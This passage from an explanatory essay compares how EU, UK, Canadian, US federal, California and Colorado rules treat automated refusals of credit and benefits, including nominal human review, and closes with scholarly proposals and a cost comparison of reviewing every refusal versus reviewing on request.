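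She will probably have to wait for it. The Act's main duties for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but Barczentewicz reports that negotiators agreed in May to delay them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it relies on the same classification of high-risk systems.

### Britain permits automation with safeguards

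British law used to contain the same Article 22. Parliament replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

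For other data, a bank can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In return, Article 22C gives the applicant the four safeguards in the ICO's draft guidance: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. She gets these safeguards whether the software refuses her on its own or the clerk approves everything it decides, because the clerk's involvement isn't meaningful.

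If a person does review her file properly, the safeguards no longer apply, even if the software's recommendation strongly influenced the result. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks for protection in a much older rule that public authorities must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. In the 1970s the education secretary ordered Tameside council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost in court because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the council could make the selection without those teachers.

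Samiul Huq argues that the same duty to inquire applies when an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation. The official should check the facts of the case, and the authority should know whether the system is suitable and reliable. On this view, a benefits office that had never tested its software would be open to challenge even if a conscientious official had signed the refusal.

The case would still be hard to win. Courts mostly let the authority decide how much to inquire, and they step in only when no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The duty also binds only public bodies, so it wouldn't help someone a bank had refused.

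### Canada requires a person for serious decisions

Canada's federal government has followed a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Before a department uses software to make or assist a decision about someone, it must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, ranging from Level I, for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, to Level IV, for those with very serious, irreversible effects. The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

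This technique avoids arguments about exceptions and consent, and it requires human decisions in the cases where mistakes do the most damage. The directive also requires departments to explain refusals and tell people how to challenge them, and it covers systems that only advise. But it is an internal government policy, not a statute. It doesn't apply to private banks, so it wouldn't help the credit card applicant, though it might help someone seeking a federal loan or benefit.

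The design has two weaknesses. Departments assess their own systems, so a department that wants to automate has a reason to answer the questionnaire optimistically, although it must publish the result. And a clerk who approves every output arguably satisfies the requirement that a person make the final decision, since her signature makes it final. At the two highest levels, the directive would therefore clearly forbid a department from using the bank's first arrangement but might allow the second, which would leave the person affected no better off.

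### American lenders must give reasons

The oldest of these rules dates from 1976, when the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders explain refusals. A lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it isn't enough to cite internal standards or to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

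A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau, give the applicant the score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If she disputes something, the bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days.

These rules are close to ideal for the woman with the missing credit limit. The notice might give "balances too high compared with credit limits" as a reason. She knows her real limit, so she can order her report, see that the limit is missing and dispute the error. She has the same rights whether software refused her, the clerk approved the refusal or a loan officer spent an hour on her file, and she doesn't need to find out which.

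But the rules give her no right to speak to anyone at the bank or to make the bank reconsider. Once the bureau corrects her file, she has to apply again. The rules also depend on the lender giving accurate reasons. A scorecard's points show which factors lowered her score most, but with more complicated models the lender has to estimate this, and its estimate may be plausible but wrong.

### California's test of human involvement

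California and Colorado will both start regulating automated decisions on 1 January 2027, using very different definitions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them.

California's rules come under its consumer privacy law. They apply when a business uses software to "substantially replace" human decision-making about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or health care. Software does this if it produces a decision without human involvement, which the rules define strictly. A human reviewer must:

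1. know how to interpret and use the software's output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The clerk who approves everything fails the second part, and perhaps all three. She would still fail the second part if she had the authority and the training but only 30 seconds per file. The ICO's approach in Britain is much the same and just as hard to enforce.

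A business covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the software and explain what will happen if they opt out. It must also either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer, for example, needn't offer either if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. People can also ask how the software processed their information and what output it produced.

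The privacy law covers businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million a year. Smaller firms are covered only if they process the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or make most of their money from selling or sharing personal data. The law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law. That could exclude many bank loans from the rules, even though the rules list lending as a significant decision.

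From 1 July 2027, a separate California law, SB 947, will require employers that rely mainly on software when dismissing a worker to have a person corroborate the decision. Corroboration suggests finding support outside the software's output rather than just signing off on it. Unlike an appeal, it happens before the worker loses the job. If software marks a warehouse worker as too slow, for example, a supervisor might check for a broken scanner or an injury before deciding.

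### Colorado's wider test

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, replaced an earlier AI act that never took effect. It covers software that produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, provided the output "materially influences" the result. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Clerical uses don't count. The law has no exemption for small businesses. Unlike California's rules, it covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

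A bank whose use of a human reviewer takes it outside California's rules might therefore still be covered by Colorado's. If a loan officer reads the whole file, gives the score considerable weight and refuses the application because of it, she has been meaningfully involved, but the score has also materially influenced the decision.

After an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe the decision in plain language, including the software's role in it. The person affected can ask how to correct inaccurate data but can't demand a correction to a score or prediction. The law also provides for review by a trained person with authority to override the decision.

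The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on them on 26 October. The draft rules would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut the presumption by, for example, producing evidence from the time of the decision that staff had independently reviewed substantial information.

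Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion on independent grounds would still trigger it, and would do so more often as the software improved. He also warns that businesses would have less reason to pay for human review if the review didn't exempt them from the rules.

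If the software and an independent reviewer would each refuse the same 15 of 100 applicants, the presumption covers all 15 refusals even though the software changed none of them. But the applicant can't know what the reviewer thought or see the bank's files, while the bank can keep notes. The presumption therefore puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did in the Uber case. It could still be too broad if the state demanded more detailed notes than an ordinary careful reviewer would make.

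Crenshaw also wants Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold, because they exercise no discretion. That would leave a serious gap, because it would exclude software like Robodebt's, which applied a fixed averaging rule.

### The same refusal under each rule

| Rule | Software refuses her | A clerk approves every refusal | A loan officer properly examines her file |
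|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Banned unless an exception applies; explanation, human intervention and a right to contest | The same | Article 22 doesn't apply, unless the bank still draws strongly on a bureau's score |
| EU AI Act, probably from December 2027 | Explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The same | The same, if the decision is based on the AI's output |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Allowed; information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | The same | None of these safeguards |
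| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV (federal programmes only) | Not allowed | Arguably allowed | Allowed |
| US federal credit law | Specific reasons; a free credit report and a right to dispute it | The same | The same |
| California, if its rules cover the loan | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | The same | None of these rights |
| Colorado | Notice, description, correction and human review | The same | The same, if the output materially influenced the decision |

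Legislators and regulators anticipated nominal review, and all of these rules except Canada's directive treat it as no review at all, so the clerk's signature makes no legal difference almost everywhere. It still makes a practical difference where a right applies only if no human was involved, because the applicant can't use that right until she discovers that the clerk did nothing. Rules that apply regardless of who decided, such as the American duty to give reasons, avoid this problem.

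These rules let her learn why the bank refused her, correct her data or ask for another look, but the bank is still free to refuse her the credit card. A benefit claimant is in a stronger position once she has shown the mistake, because the agency must pay anyone who qualifies.

### Whether the law should ask for a person

Much of this law assumes that involving a human protects the people affected. Aziz Huq tests that assumption by considering four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: people decide more accurately; the person affected can take part and hear reasons; machines fail to reason or to treat that person as an individual; and machine decisions harm society more widely. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He also thinks the distinction between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks, because people design the software and often hear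 the appeals, so the dispute is really about when they take part.

He describes how in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes far less often, so requiring human judgement left more dangerous pipes in the ground.

Aziz Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if predicted rates match actual rates, so about ten of every 100 people given a 10% risk of default do default. He also intends the right to address unfair procedure, privacy and discrimination. It would direct attention to whether the system works, which people can't judge from a reviewer's job title.

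A system can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about one person. Suppose 2% of a bank's files lack a credit limit. The bank could adjust its model until the predicted default rates were right for each score, but a woman whose limit was missing would still get a score that didn't reflect how she used credit. Aziz Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her in error, and it took one conscientious person to look into it. Getting her housing through a court case about the system's average accuracy would have been slow.

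In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) accepted that people should be involved in decisions but doubted that the law ensured they were. He used "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp the result, and examined self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records and social media moderation. He argued that the rules for automated decisions didn't apply once a person had given this kind of approval. He wanted legislators to stop treating human and machine control as alternatives, and to set conditions for real human agency, such as enough time, suitable qualifications, access to information and authority to change the outcome.

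Legislators have since moved closer to Wagner's position. Britain's and California's definitions don't count nominal review as human involvement, and Colorado's covers decisions shared between a person and a machine. The remaining gap is mostly a problem of proof. California's second condition implies that the reviewer needs time but doesn't specify how much, and it may be the easiest condition for a busy employer to evade.

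*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Experiments, including Green's own with Chen, give reason to doubt this. Green argues that the policies therefore fail to help, and also do harm by reassuring the public about faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the staff who operate them.

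He would move the main check to before an agency adopts the software. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and show evidence that the human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency that planned to rely on our clerk for oversight would have to test whether clerks like her catch any errors. If they caught none, it would have to improve the software, give the clerk more information or abandon the plan.

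Green's is the best-targeted of the three proposals, because a single prior test can prevent thousands of wrong decisions. But the test depends on the information the agency supplies, and Robodebt's cabinet proposal was misleading. The scheme also covers only government, and no obvious body could give a bank's algorithm democratic approval. Finally, it asks agencies to justify only the algorithm, whereas a fair version would also compare it with the human procedure it replaces, which may be worse.

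### Review as a way to correct mistakes

The evidence against human reviewers mostly concerns people who look at the same file as the algorithm and try to improve on its prediction. In an appeal, the applicant brings information the software didn't have, which the experiments found to be the most useful advantage a reviewer can have. The credit card applicant can send a statement that shows her real limit, and reading it takes no special skill at prediction. Access to new information is a better defence of human review than any claim that people have superior judgement.

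An applicant can contest a decision effectively only if she knows what to contest. Crenshaw objects to Colorado's draft rules requiring deployers to name the sources of their data, such as a particular bureau or employer. He proposes disclosing only categories of sources, because tracing every source may be impossible for a large business and could expose it to fraud or reveal trade secrets. But the category "consumer reporting agencies" is much less useful to the applicant than the name of the bureau with the wrong record. US credit law has long required lenders to name the bureau, so lenders, at least, can identify their direct source. His objection is more persuasive for sources further back, which a deployer may never have dealt with.

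He makes similar complaints about time and cost. The draft gives a deployer that doesn't hold the relevant data 15 days to list every third party that does, and he asks for 45. He also wants at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the compliance date, or a grace period. The department has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and he points out that this isn't binding. The department also hasn't published an estimate of compliance costs, and it should, because they depend heavily on which kind of review the law requires.

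In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses 50,000 applicants a year, 1,000 of them because of faulty data, and a proper review costs $30.

| | Review every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per year | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost | $1,500,000 | $90,000 |
| Faulty refusals corrected | 1,000 at most | 250 |
| Cost per correction | At least $1,500 | $360 |

Review on request costs far less per corrected mistake, which supports Britain's safeguards and California's appeal option over a rule that a person must examine every case. But it leaves 750 people wrongly refused because they didn't ask, and those who don't ask may be the least able to cope with a refusal. Better notices would prompt more of them to ask. The bank could also program the software to stop whenever a credit limit is missing and ask the applicant for it, which might prevent many of the 1,000 errors for less than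 either kind of review costs. No right to a human decision would require that change, but a regulator who asked how the system could fail, before the bank switched it on, might well insist on it.
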